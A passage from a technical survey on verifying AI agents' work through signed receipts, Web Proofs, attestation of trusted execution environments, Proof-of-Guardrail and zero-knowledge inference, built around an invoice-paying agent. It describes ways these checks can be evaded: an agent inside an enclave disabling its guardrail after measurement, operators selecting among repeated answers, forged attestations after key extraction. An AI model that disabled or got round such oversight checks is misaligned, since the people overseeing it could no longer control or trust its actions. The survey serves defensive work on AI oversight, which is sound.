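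The receipt format also has a gap, because the signature doesn't cover the result count. It covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although the paper states that changing the count would invalidate it. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change five invoices to three, and only a comparison with the original tool output would reveal it.

The paper's title refers to its argument against using zero-knowledge proofs to check a model's computation. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, but a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement. If the agent tells the accounts department that it paid an invoice when it didn't, the proof is still valid. Receipts are therefore more useful to a company that wants to know whether to believe its agent, and they are also much faster.

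The argument doesn't apply to outsiders, because the company holds the signing key. The company could also replace the model without affecting any receipt. Receipts also can't correct wrong data from a tool. In the test, 98.7% of the claims the system rated "fully verified" were correct, and most of the errors came from bad tool output. The paper acknowledges that receipts and proofs address different threats and that a company could use both.

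### Web Proofs, for services that sign nothing

Most web services don't give customers signed records they could show to others. A browser's connection to a bank, for example, uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https", but both ends hold the same secret key. The customer could therefore use that key to forge a reply from the bank. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) says that a record of a session you ran alone is as convincing as a screenshot.

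A Web Proof solves this by bringing a second party into the connection. (The technique is also called zkTLS.) TLSNotary is an open-source version from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation. Suppose the company wants to prove to its auditor what the bank's website reported about invoice INV-2207. Following TLSNotary's *Introduction*, the steps would be:

1. The company's software opens a connection to the bank together with a notary. Each holds only part of the session key. They operate the connection through multi-party computation, which lets them use the whole key without either of them seeing it.
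2. The company logs in and requests the payment's status. The bank sees an ordinary connection from the company, and the notary never sees the contents.
3. The company reads the bank's reply. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange and to the server's identity, which fixes both without revealing them.
4. The company shows the auditor the payee, the amount and the status, and hides its password and account balance. It can also prove a statement about a hidden value, for example that the balance exceeds 10,000 euros.
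5. The auditor checks the notary's signature, the bank's certificate, and that the visible text matches the commitment.

The notary has to take part while the connection is open. If the company made the payment last month without a notary, it can't add one to that session now, but it can open a new session with a notary and prove what the bank's website shows today.

Together, the company and the notary hold the whole key, so they could forge a reply from the bank that would pass all the auditor's checks. The cryptography keeps the data private and prevents the company from altering the text it reveals, but the auditor has to trust the notary's word that the session took place.

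An auditor who is online at the time can avoid this by taking the notary's place as the second party. The bank could do the same when the company's agent calls its model provider. Otherwise, the auditor can require proofs from several independent notaries. Each notary needs a separate session, so this works for a payment status, which the company can look up repeatedly, but less well for a model's answer, which may differ each time. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting one notary's role among several organisations, but TLSNotary's developers wrote in June 2026 that this is not yet practical.

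The joint computation also uses a lot of bandwidth, so TLSNotary (2026) introduced a proxy mode in April. In this mode, the second party only forwards the encrypted traffic, and the company later proves that its text matches that traffic. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, this adds a network risk, because an attacker can deceive the proxy by redirecting its connection to a fake bank. Some websites may also block a proxy that connects from a data centre, as TLSNotary (2026) warned in May. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recommends the joint computation when much is at stake.

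TLSNotary was still in development in June 2026 and supported only version 1.2 of TLS, so it couldn't connect to a server that required version 1.3. PSE, the lab that develops it, listed work on version 1.3 as paused in a roadmap and planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

### One proof for each component

An agent's work usually passes through several services, and no single method suits them all. In the VET framework of Grigor and colleagues, the Agent Identity Document therefore assigns each component its own kind of proof. A shortened version for the invoice agent might be:

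```
{
  "agent_name": "invoice-agent",
  "core": {
    "model": "approved-model-v3",
    "endpoint": "api.model-provider.example",
    "injection_algorithm_uid": "sha256:91d0...",
    "parsing_algorithm_uid": "sha256:5b7e...",
    "verification": {
      "TLSNotary": {"notary_public_key": "04c9..."}}
  },
  "tools": [
    {"name": "exchange_rates",
     "endpoint": "rates.example",
     "verification": {
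       "TEEProxy": {"code_hash": "sha256:e2a6..."}}}
  ]
}
```

The injection algorithm turns the agent's text into a request to the model provider, and the parsing algorithm extracts text and tool calls from the reply. The document includes a hash of each, so the company can't change how it words its requests without detection. A hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier.

For each step, the auditor checks the proof that the document calls for and checks that the request and reply fit the two algorithms. The steps also have to fit together. If the model's reply names one payee and the next tool call names another, the auditor rejects the record. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound, but only against attackers whom every component's proof can resist:

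Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool1 ∩ Adv_tool2 ∩ …

where each Adv is the set of attackers that a proof withstands. An attacker who can break the proof for the exchange rates can therefore corrupt the agent's record even if the notary for the model is honest.

The comparison of methods includes the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the code it loaded. It lists each method's overhead as a rough multiple of an ordinary run.

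| Method | Suitable component | What the auditor must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | A remote service that receives secrets | The notary and the service | 2–5× |
| TEE proxy | A remote service with public data | The hardware and the service | About 1× |
| Local TEE | A model or tool on the operator's machine | The hardware | 1–1.3× |
| Repetition by a committee | A small program that always gives the same result | A majority of the committee | One run per member |
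| Cryptographic proof of the computation | A very small program | The cryptography | 100–10,000× |

A TEE proxy is a program in a TEE that forwards requests to a service and signs a record of the exchange. *πCreds* (2026) credits the idea to a system called Town Crier and credits DECO, another system, with the main cryptographic alternative. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, the proxy added at most about 20% to a call. The proxy handles passwords and prompts in readable form, so anyone who breaks the TEE's confidentiality can read them, whereas a Web Proof notary never has them in that form.

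### A trading agent, and what its proofs cost

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to show how the methods combine. It collects prices from CoinGecko and forecasts from the betting site Polymarket, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to trade, and places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. The market data is public, so a TEE proxy handles it. The calls to the model contain a secret access key and perhaps a private trading strategy, so VeriTrade uses Web Proofs for those. Every trade comes with a record that anyone can check against the agent's identity document.

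A trading decision averaged 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof for the model and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy, over 20 runs each. Grigor and colleagues considered the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable for an agent that trades periodically.

They describe the overhead of Web Proofs as typically below three times a direct call. That holds for short conversations, but the delay grows because the software sends the whole conversation to the model again with each message. These are the times for a single message, with the multiple of a direct call in brackets:

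| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

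By the 32nd message, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still took less than three times as long as a direct call. The later multiples are probably somewhat too high because they compare a message late in a long conversation with a direct call that had no history. Messages in a full 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 4.2 seconds on average, or 2.3 times as long as a direct call.

The multiples also exaggerate the differences between models. A Web Proof added 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to the first message and 4 to 5 seconds to the 32nd, whichever model answered. The added time depends on the amount of text and not on the model's size, so slower models have lower multiples. Even the five-second delay hardly matters when an agent is processing an invoice.

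The amount of data could be a bigger obstacle. Each test request was 500 bytes and each reply about 1 KB. The researchers' own notary accepted up to 64 KB in each direction per session, and the public one accepted only 4 KB from the agent. An invoice agent that sends its instructions, tool descriptions and the text of several PDFs could exceed even the larger limit. Summarising older messages would help, as Grigor and colleagues suggest, but the summary might leave out information an auditor later needs.

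The first design had a similar problem. It opened one long connection for the whole conversation, which took 9.8 seconds to set up and had room for only six messages. The later design uses a new connection for every message and prepares it while the previous one is still in use, which cut the setup to 1.5 seconds. Running the notary inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which makes it harder to corrupt, lengthened a session of 32 messages by only 12%.

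### Genuine answers that the operator selected

VET can prove that an answer came from the declared agent, but not that it was the agent's only answer. Suppose the company wants to pay a dubious supplier and its agent usually refuses. The company could run the agent 20 times on the same invoice, get one approval, and send the bank that approval with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues leave the selection, suppression and reuse of answers for future work, and suggest using timestamps or public random numbers to detect old proofs.

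If each request had to include a fresh random number from the bank, the company couldn't reuse last month's approval, but it could still make 20 attempts with the same number. The bank would do better to act as the second party in the session with the model provider and allow one session per invoice. The company could then rehearse in private but couldn't choose among several witnessed answers. The bank would have to be online for every decision, which seems realistic only for large payments.

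Web Proofs also don't verify that what the service sends is true. If the model provider runs a cheaper model than the one it names, the proof is still valid. If the company hides part of its prompt, the auditor needs a further proof that the hidden part follows the declared template. Otherwise, the hidden part could contain an instruction to approve everything from one supplier.

### Signed facts before the payment

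Receipts and Web Proofs show what a service received or returned, but not whether the goods arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the systems that record such facts should sign them before the action is allowed to run. This is modelled on how institutions already control powerful people. For example, a doctor needs a valid licence and a drug-interaction check to prescribe a controlled drug, but nobody has to monitor the doctor's reasoning.

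For the invoice, the agent would have no power to pay. It would act as a courier:

1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, that it wants to pay INV-2207. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks the purchasing system whether the order is valid, the warehouse whether the goods arrived, and the supplier register which account to pay. Each signs its answer with its own key, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
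3. The agent takes the answers to the hub, which checks every signature, identifier and expiry time, and that no answer is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy, written in a language such as Cedar, to the signed facts. If the policy allows the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a narrow credential to do so.

The warehouse's answer could be:

```
{
  "source_id": "warehouse",
  "intent_id": "int-c208",
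  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:05:00Z",
  "payload": {"order": "PO-1184", "goods_received": true},
  "signature": "..."
}
```

An ordinary policy engine accepts whatever order details the host program gives it. Here the host program can't alter them without invalidating a signature, and a hijacked agent can't invent a delivery. The hub can also sign a receipt for a completed action, and a later action may require that receipt. For example, the company could refuse to pay an invoice until the hub has a receipt for the purchase order's approval.

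Each answer should identify the order or version it concerns, as the warehouse's does with its order number, and the policy should compare that with the action. In Salfeld-Nebgen's own example, about releasing software, the signed answer records that the tests passed but not which version was tested. An agent could then get a passing result for one version and release another under the same identifier.

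Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. A warehouse clerk may confirm a delivery without opening the box, and the company may return the goods in the minutes before the answer expires. The hub also can't recognise a harmful plan whose steps are each legitimate. Collecting several signatures takes time, so the method suits large or irreversible actions better than routine ones. The paper includes a proof of concept but no measurements of delay or resistance to attack.

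How far the signatures can be trusted also depends on who holds the keys. If one administrator controls the purchasing system, the warehouse system and the supplier register, that person can approve a payment alone. If the company owns all three systems, their signatures protect it from a hijacked agent, but a dishonest company could still deceive the bank. A signature from the delivery firm would give the bank better evidence that the goods arrived.

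## Hardware attestation of the agent and its safeguards

The bank can sign what it received and a delivery firm can sign what it delivered, but neither has seen the programs on the company's server. If the company promises that a policy engine checks every payment, the bank must take the company's word that the engine is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide better evidence. It runs code that the machine's administrator can't read or change with ordinary software, and it produces a signed statement identifying that code. Producing and checking that statement is called remote attestation.

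### From loading the code to opening a session

Suppose the company puts its payment gateway, which contains the policy engine and the bank credentials, in TEE. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the procedure for that AI company's encrypted model service. For the gateway, the steps would be:

1. The company loads the gateway into the TEE. The processor computes a hash of the code and settings, called the measurement, *m*.
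2. The gateway generates a key pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves, and the public key is *pk*.
3. The bank sends a new random number, *n*, as a challenge.
4. The processor signs a report that contains *m*, the version *v* of its own security software, and a hash that ties the gateway's key to the bank's challenge.
5. The bank checks that the signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, that *v* is up to date, that debugging is off, that the hash matches its own challenge and the gateway's key, and that *m* equals the reference value for the approved gateway.
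6. The bank opens a session that only the holder of the gateway's private key can use.

The report in step 4 has the form

report = Sign_chip(m, v, H(n ‖ pk))

The challenge prevents the company from reusing a report it obtained before it changed the gateway. Without the key, the company could forward a genuine report from a TEE and then handle the rest of the conversation on an ordinary server with no policy engine.

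Cohere uses two versions of the check. With AMD processors, software on the customer's own machine sends the challenge and examines the processor's report. With Intel processors, an Intel service does this and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The token saves the customer work, but it means that Intel is assessing its own processors.

The measurement covers only what the processor loaded, so it doesn't change when the gateway reads a forged PDF. It also can't reveal a programming error in the approved gateway, because the approved measurement already includes that error.

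Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, whereas Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of an application. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that using a virtual machine makes it easier to move a complete agent into a TEE but enlarges the trusted computing base. In their model of a protected agent, the credentials, local memory and policy checks are inside the TEE, while external tools and storage are outside it or only partly covered. They found no established framework that combines these pieces for agents in production.

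### Confidential GPUs and their overhead

The payment gateway needs only an ordinary processor. But a company that runs the language model, or a model provider that wants to prove what it runs, also has to protect the graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's arithmetic. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this, in which the GPU produces its own signed report, and the hardware and its drivers encrypt data travelling between the processor and the GPU.

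Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that arithmetic hardly slows down. On Nvidia's B300, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Language models still lost 13 to 27% of their throughput, because data moved much more slowly between the processor and the GPU. A sustained transfer to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, each small transfer had a long fixed delay, and transfers that normally overlap had to wait for one another. Software that serves language models makes many small transfers and relies on overlapping them. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test.

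In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a much smaller loss of 1 to 3% on the B200 with well-configured software, but a loss of 30 to 40% with standard software. They traced much of the difference to the commands the processor sends to the GPU, which each took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a small test program, confidential mode made one step of text generation take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent about 181 commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one prepared batch.

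Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older GPU in Google's cloud. In confidential mode, the first word of an answer took 22% longer to appear with a small model and 28% longer with a larger one. They report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the confidential throughput. Measured against normal throughput, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%.

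| Study | Hardware | Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
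| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% |

The results agree more than they seem to, because both studies of the newer GPUs traced the loss to communication and recovered much of it by changing software. *EnclaveX* (2026) is consistent with this, since it found that the penalty on an H200 shrinks as inputs and batches of requests grow and the GPU spends more of its time calculating. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, both confidential computing companies. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity at first and then measuring, which seems sensible for anyone who hasn't tuned the software. The overhead would add a noticeable cost for a provider with thousands of GPUs, though an accounts department would hardly notice the delay.

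Models that need several GPUs raise a further problem. On the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, the machine's owner controls the switch that connects the GPUs. The customer can verify that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but can't verify the program that manages the switch or the routes that program has set up.

### A TRACE record for one payment

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format that combines attestation with other facts about an agent's work. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. PyPI's *TRACE*, the page for its software package, includes an example for a payments agent. Adapted to the invoice agent, the record would be:

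```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:agentrust.io,2026:trace-v0.1",
  "iat": 1796637660,
  "subject": "spiffe://buyer.example/invoice-agent",
  "model": {"provider": "model-provider",
            "model_id": "approved-model-v3",
            "version": "20261001",
            "weights_digest": "sha256:a3f8..."},
  "runtime": {"platform": "amd-sev-snp",
              "measurement": "sha384:c9e4...",
              "rim_uri": "reference-values.example/gateway"},
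  "policy": {"bundle_hash": "sha256:b2c3...",
             "enforcement_mode": "enforce",
             "version": "1.2.0"},
  "data_class": "confidential",
  "tool_transcript": {"hash": "sha256:d4e5...",
                      "call_count": 3},
  "build_provenance": {"slsa_level": 2,
                       "builder": "build-service.example",
                       "digest": "sha256:e5f6..."},
  "appraisal": {"status": "affirming",
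                "verifier": "verifier.example",
                "policy_ref": "verifier.example/agent-v1"},
  "transparency": "registry.example/claim/f2a8d1",
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                  "x": "MEkw...", "y": "..."}}
}
```

The gateway signs the whole record with the private key that matches `cnf`, so nobody can change a field afterwards without detection. The signature doesn't make a field true, though, and the support for each one varies a good deal:

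| Field | Meaning | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | Version of the format | The gateway's signature, which is enough for a label |
| `iat` | Time of issue | The gateway's signature and the accuracy of its clock |
| `subject` | The agent's name | The company's certificate issuer, if the bank checks the certificate |
| `model` | The declared model | The company's word, if the model runs elsewhere |
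| `runtime` | Type of TEE and measurement | Hardware, if the bank also gets the processor's report |
| `policy` (hash and mode) | The rules, and whether they can block a call | Hardware, if the approved gateway measures them |
| `policy` (version) | A label for the rules | The company's word |
| `data_class` | Sensitivity of the data | The company's word |
| `tool_transcript` | Calls through the gateway | The gateway's signature, plus hardware evidence that the approved gateway was running |
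| `build_provenance` | How somebody built the software | The build service's signature, if the bank fetches and checks it |
| `appraisal` | Somebody's verdict on the hardware evidence | The verifier's signature, if the bank gets it |
| `transparency` | Entry in a public log | The log's signed receipt |
| `cnf` | The gateway's public key | Hardware, if the processor's report includes the key |

The published example shows why the many conditions in the table matter. It gives the measurement as text but contains neither the processor's signed report nor a signed verdict, so a bank that received only this record would have no hardware evidence. The name `rim_uri` suggests a link to reference values, but the field holds the address of AMD's certificate service, which can help confirm that a chip is genuine but can't identify the program behind a measurement. The `iat` value converts to 23 June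 2025, but the log entry is dated 23 June 2026. These are probably slips in an early draft, but a bank's software should be able to catch them.

The `policy` field has a subtler weakness. AgenTrust's *cMCP*, an open-source gateway that produces TRACE records, hashes its own code, rules and configuration when it starts. With TDX and SEV-SNP, it puts the hash in a part of the report that the program can fill in freely, and the processor signs this part without checking it. A modified gateway could therefore insert the hash of the approved rules and apply different ones. To rule this out, the bank must also check the processor's own measurement, which has to cover the gateway program. The setting for an expected measurement is optional in cMCP's configuration file.

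A correct policy hash also gives little assurance if the gateway runs in "advisory" mode, which logs a refusal but lets the payment through. The current version of cMCP measures its configuration, including the mode. The June version measured only the rules, according to PyPI's *cMCP*.

The `platform` value also matters because cMCP's automatic hardware selection now checks for a TPM, a security chip that records how a machine started, before SEV-SNP or TDX. AgenTrust rates TPM evidence as medium and evidence from the other two as high, so a company might get the weaker kind without noticing. cMCP's software mode provides no hardware evidence, so everything the table attributes to hardware depends on trusting the company.

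Siddique (2026) notes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a record covers the gateway but not yet the tool's server. It doesn't cover the agent's program either, because the agent runs outside the gateway. The bank learns that approved rules applied to the request, but any program the gateway accepted could have sent it. Like other logs, `tool_transcript` would also miss a payment made with a spare credential.

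By default, cMCP accepts an attestation for 24 hours and issues one record per session. It can also issue a record for each call, and for payments the bank would do better to require this and send its own challenge. Siddique reports that cMCP's verifier has passed tests with genuine evidence from an Azure machine with SEV-SNP and a Google machine with TDX. cMCP is still a developer preview.

### The model field when another company runs the model

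The published TRACE example names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic doesn't release those weights, so a company that calls the model over the internet can't compute the hash. It could only copy a value from someone else, and the example has no field for the provider's signature.

The code in an attested gateway can check the certificate of the provider's server and send a request that names the approved model. If the bank trusts that code, it knows that the request reached the right company. As with a Web Proof, the bank still can't tell whether the provider answered with a cheaper model.

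The company could instead run an open-weight model in its own TEE, with a confidential GPU, and have the measured program hash the weights as it loads them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE says that having the right weights on the server doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified.

Alternatively, the provider could attest its own servers. Every response from Cohere's encrypted service includes an attestation certificate, which the company could keep with its TRACE record. Cohere lists the firmware, operating system kernel and inference software among the measured components but doesn't name the weights, so the bank should ask whether the measurement covers them.

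### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues use attestation to show only that a particular safeguard processed an answer. Their design separates the safeguard, which has to be public, from the agent, which the developer may want to keep secret. The developer publishes a wrapper program *f* that contains the safeguard. The TEE loads and measures *f*, which then loads the private agent. The agent's messages, and its tool calls where relevant, have to pass through *f*.

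For a request *x* and an answer *r*, the TEE signs the measurement of *f* together with

d = Hash(x, r)

The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, hashes the request and answer, and compares both results with the signed statement. For the invoice agent, the bank could confirm, without seeing the company's prompts, that a fraud filter had processed a payment request.

As in VET, a developer could still choose among several answers to the same request. The hash also doesn't include a random number from the user, so the developer could reuse an old answer.

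Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and reply to strangers on messaging services. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, with GPT-5.1 as the model, and also set up a Telegram bot that supplied a proof on request. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

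| Task | Ordinary server | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answer to a safety test question | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Answer to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the signed statement took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The response times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a company with real payments to protect could easily afford.

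When the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement no longer matched in any of ten attempts. However, the Llama Guard model ran outside the enclave, and the enclave's code called it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models run by others. The proof therefore shows that approved code asked OpenRouter for a Llama Guard verdict and acted on the reply, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter that the reply came from Llama Guard. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust such services, and they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

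The earlier warning that proof of a guardrail isn't proof of safety applies to both Llama Guard and Loki. About four in ten of Llama Guard's alarms were false. Loki missed 19% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 39% of the true ones.

A forged invoice could pass even a perfect content filter. If the forger only replaces the supplier's account number, the document contains nothing offensive or dangerous for Llama Guard to flag. The rule that compares the payee with the order would stop the payment. The bank therefore needs to know which safeguard ran and whether it guards against this kind of attack.

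The wrapper can also have flaws. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might disable the guardrail after the TEE has measured it, and the measurement would stay the same. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to add only prompts to the wrapper, not their own code. This is safer but rules out many custom agents. cMCP avoids the problem by keeping the agent outside the TEE, but this leaves the agent unmeasured.

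### Linking a measurement to source code

The value `sha384:c9e4...` is useful to the bank only if someone can connect it to a program that people can read. The company could publish a reference value labelled "approved gateway" for a program that approves every payment. The bank, or someone it trusts, needs the source code and a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the code into exactly the same bytes. They can then compute the measurement themselves. Cohere publishes its code for this purpose and releases signed reference values.

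The code underneath the company's program is harder to inspect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the large cloud providers. Google signs and publishes the firmware that starts its confidential machines, but doesn't publish the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of the layer that runs beneath a customer's system on Azure, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy was built from it. In both cases, a customer can verify that the provider's intended code is running, but can't find out everything it does.

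Some instructions may also go unmeasured. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can include small programs that the operating system runs. An attack called BadAML uses such programs to read and write the machine's protected memory. According to the essay, Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables. The firmware's measurement could match even if the tables contained a backdoor.

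### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. All three need physical access to the machine. Intel describes the earlier two, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Both could expose the keys that sign SGX attestations. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham redirected memory addresses to read and change data protected by SGX. In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University only observed the encrypted traffic.

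*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX and SEV-SNP. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, while an earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000. According to the Ritual developer's essay, extracting a key took under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 minutes with TEE.fail.

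The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. When Intel's software signs an attestation, it looks up precomputed values in an order that depends on a secret number. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each value, watched the lookups during a single signature, and worked out the signing key.

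Researchers obtained the key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys from a computer that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign any TDX or SGX report they liked, on any computer. They also presented another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to prevent an earlier version of this attack.

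If the invoice company had such a key, it could write the approved gateway's measurement into a report, add the bank's challenge and its own public key, and sign the report. Every check in step 5 would pass, even if the company had never run the gateway.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of server processors, up to Xeon 6, and says that Intel doesn't promise to prevent such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that updating the processor's internal code can't change how the processor encrypts memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence of attacks outside the laboratory and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

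The chipmakers had stated this limit before the attacks. The mistake was using TEEs to avoid trusting a machine's owner, who is best placed to open the case. Some products made this mistake, including Phala's dstack. Chuang and colleagues defeated dstack and every application that relied on it.

Other attacks have needed no physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on SEV-SNP, and a flaw Google found in AMD's signature checks that allowed malicious updates to the processor's internal code. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, so the bank should reject reports from processors with outdated security software.

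### Who holds the server

After TEE.fail, the value of an attestation depends on who can physically reach the machine:

| Who holds the server | Whom the bank suspects | Value of the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A hijacked agent or a remote intruder | Good, if the software is up to date |
| The company | The company itself | Poor, because the company can extract the keys |
| A cloud provider | The company | Good, if the bank can confirm where the server is |
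| A cloud provider | The cloud provider | Limited, because it controls the building and often the firmware |

The second row matters most for a bank that doesn't trust its customer. Such a bank should give little weight to a TEE in the company's own server room, where staff could attach an interposer. If the company rented a server from a cloud provider instead, its staff would have to get past the provider's guards to do this, and the provider has little reason to help one customer cheat on invoices.

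The bank also needs evidence that the server is at the provider. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations include a signature from the provider. According to the Ritual developer's essay, a TDX report from an ordinary Google confidential machine contains no signature from Google, so the company could run Google's published firmware on its own computer and get a report that looks the same. Google does sign attestations for Confidential Space, a more restricted service that runs customers' programs in containers. Relying on a provider's signature shifts the bank's trust to the provider. The bank has to trust Amazon most, because Nitro, according to the essay, lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide.

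Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it holds a particular processor. This could let smaller hosting firms offer the same assurance as the large clouds, but the tools weren't available in June 2026. Some blockchain projects already check a machine's location or accept only listed processors, as Chuang and colleagues recommend.

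A bank that doesn't want to rely on one provider could require approval from two gateways at different clouds. A fixed payment rule gives the same result wherever it runs, so different results from the two gateways would show that something was wrong, and a cheat would have to corrupt both. The company would lose some privacy, since a second provider would hold a machine that processes its invoices.

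## Checking that the declared model produced the output

An attested gateway can show the bank that the invoice agent's request went to the declared model's provider, but it can't show what the provider ran, because only text comes back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money. It could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights with fewer bits than advertised, skip layers, cut off part of the conversation, or return an old answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds two other threats, routing services that substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way out. The reply can still read well. If the cheaper model misreads one invoice in fifty instead of one in a thousand, no single payment will reveal the switch.

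The provider can attach a mathematical proof of the computation, or somebody else can run the model again and compare the results. A proof can keep the weights secret, but producing one takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer. Running the model again takes no more computing than the original run, but whoever does it needs the weights and the agent's prompts.

### Turning a network into equations

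A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. A SNARK is a short proof of a computation that can be checked quickly. These proofs use whole numbers, so the provider must convert the model's weights and intermediate values from floating-point numbers into scaled integers. Each step of the model then becomes one or more equations, called constraints, and the provider proves that these integers satisfy all of them.

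Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, and it is surprisingly cheap to check. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, built ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. It checks a whole multiplication with one equation in a random number z. Suppose the provider claims that

```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 19  22 |
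| 3  4 | x | 7  8 | = | 43  50 |
```

If z is 10, the verifier packs the right-hand matrix into one number and compares it with a number computed from the other two:

19 + 22·10 + 43·10² + 50·10³ = 54,539

(1 + 3·10²)(5 + 6·10) + (2 + 4·10²)(7 + 8·10) = 54,539

If the provider changed any entry of the result, the two sides would be different polynomials in z of degree three or less, which can agree for at most three values of z. A changed result would therefore almost certainly fail the check, as long as z comes from a very large set and the provider must commit to the result before learning z. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method cuts the number of constraints from about 69 billion to about 34 million.

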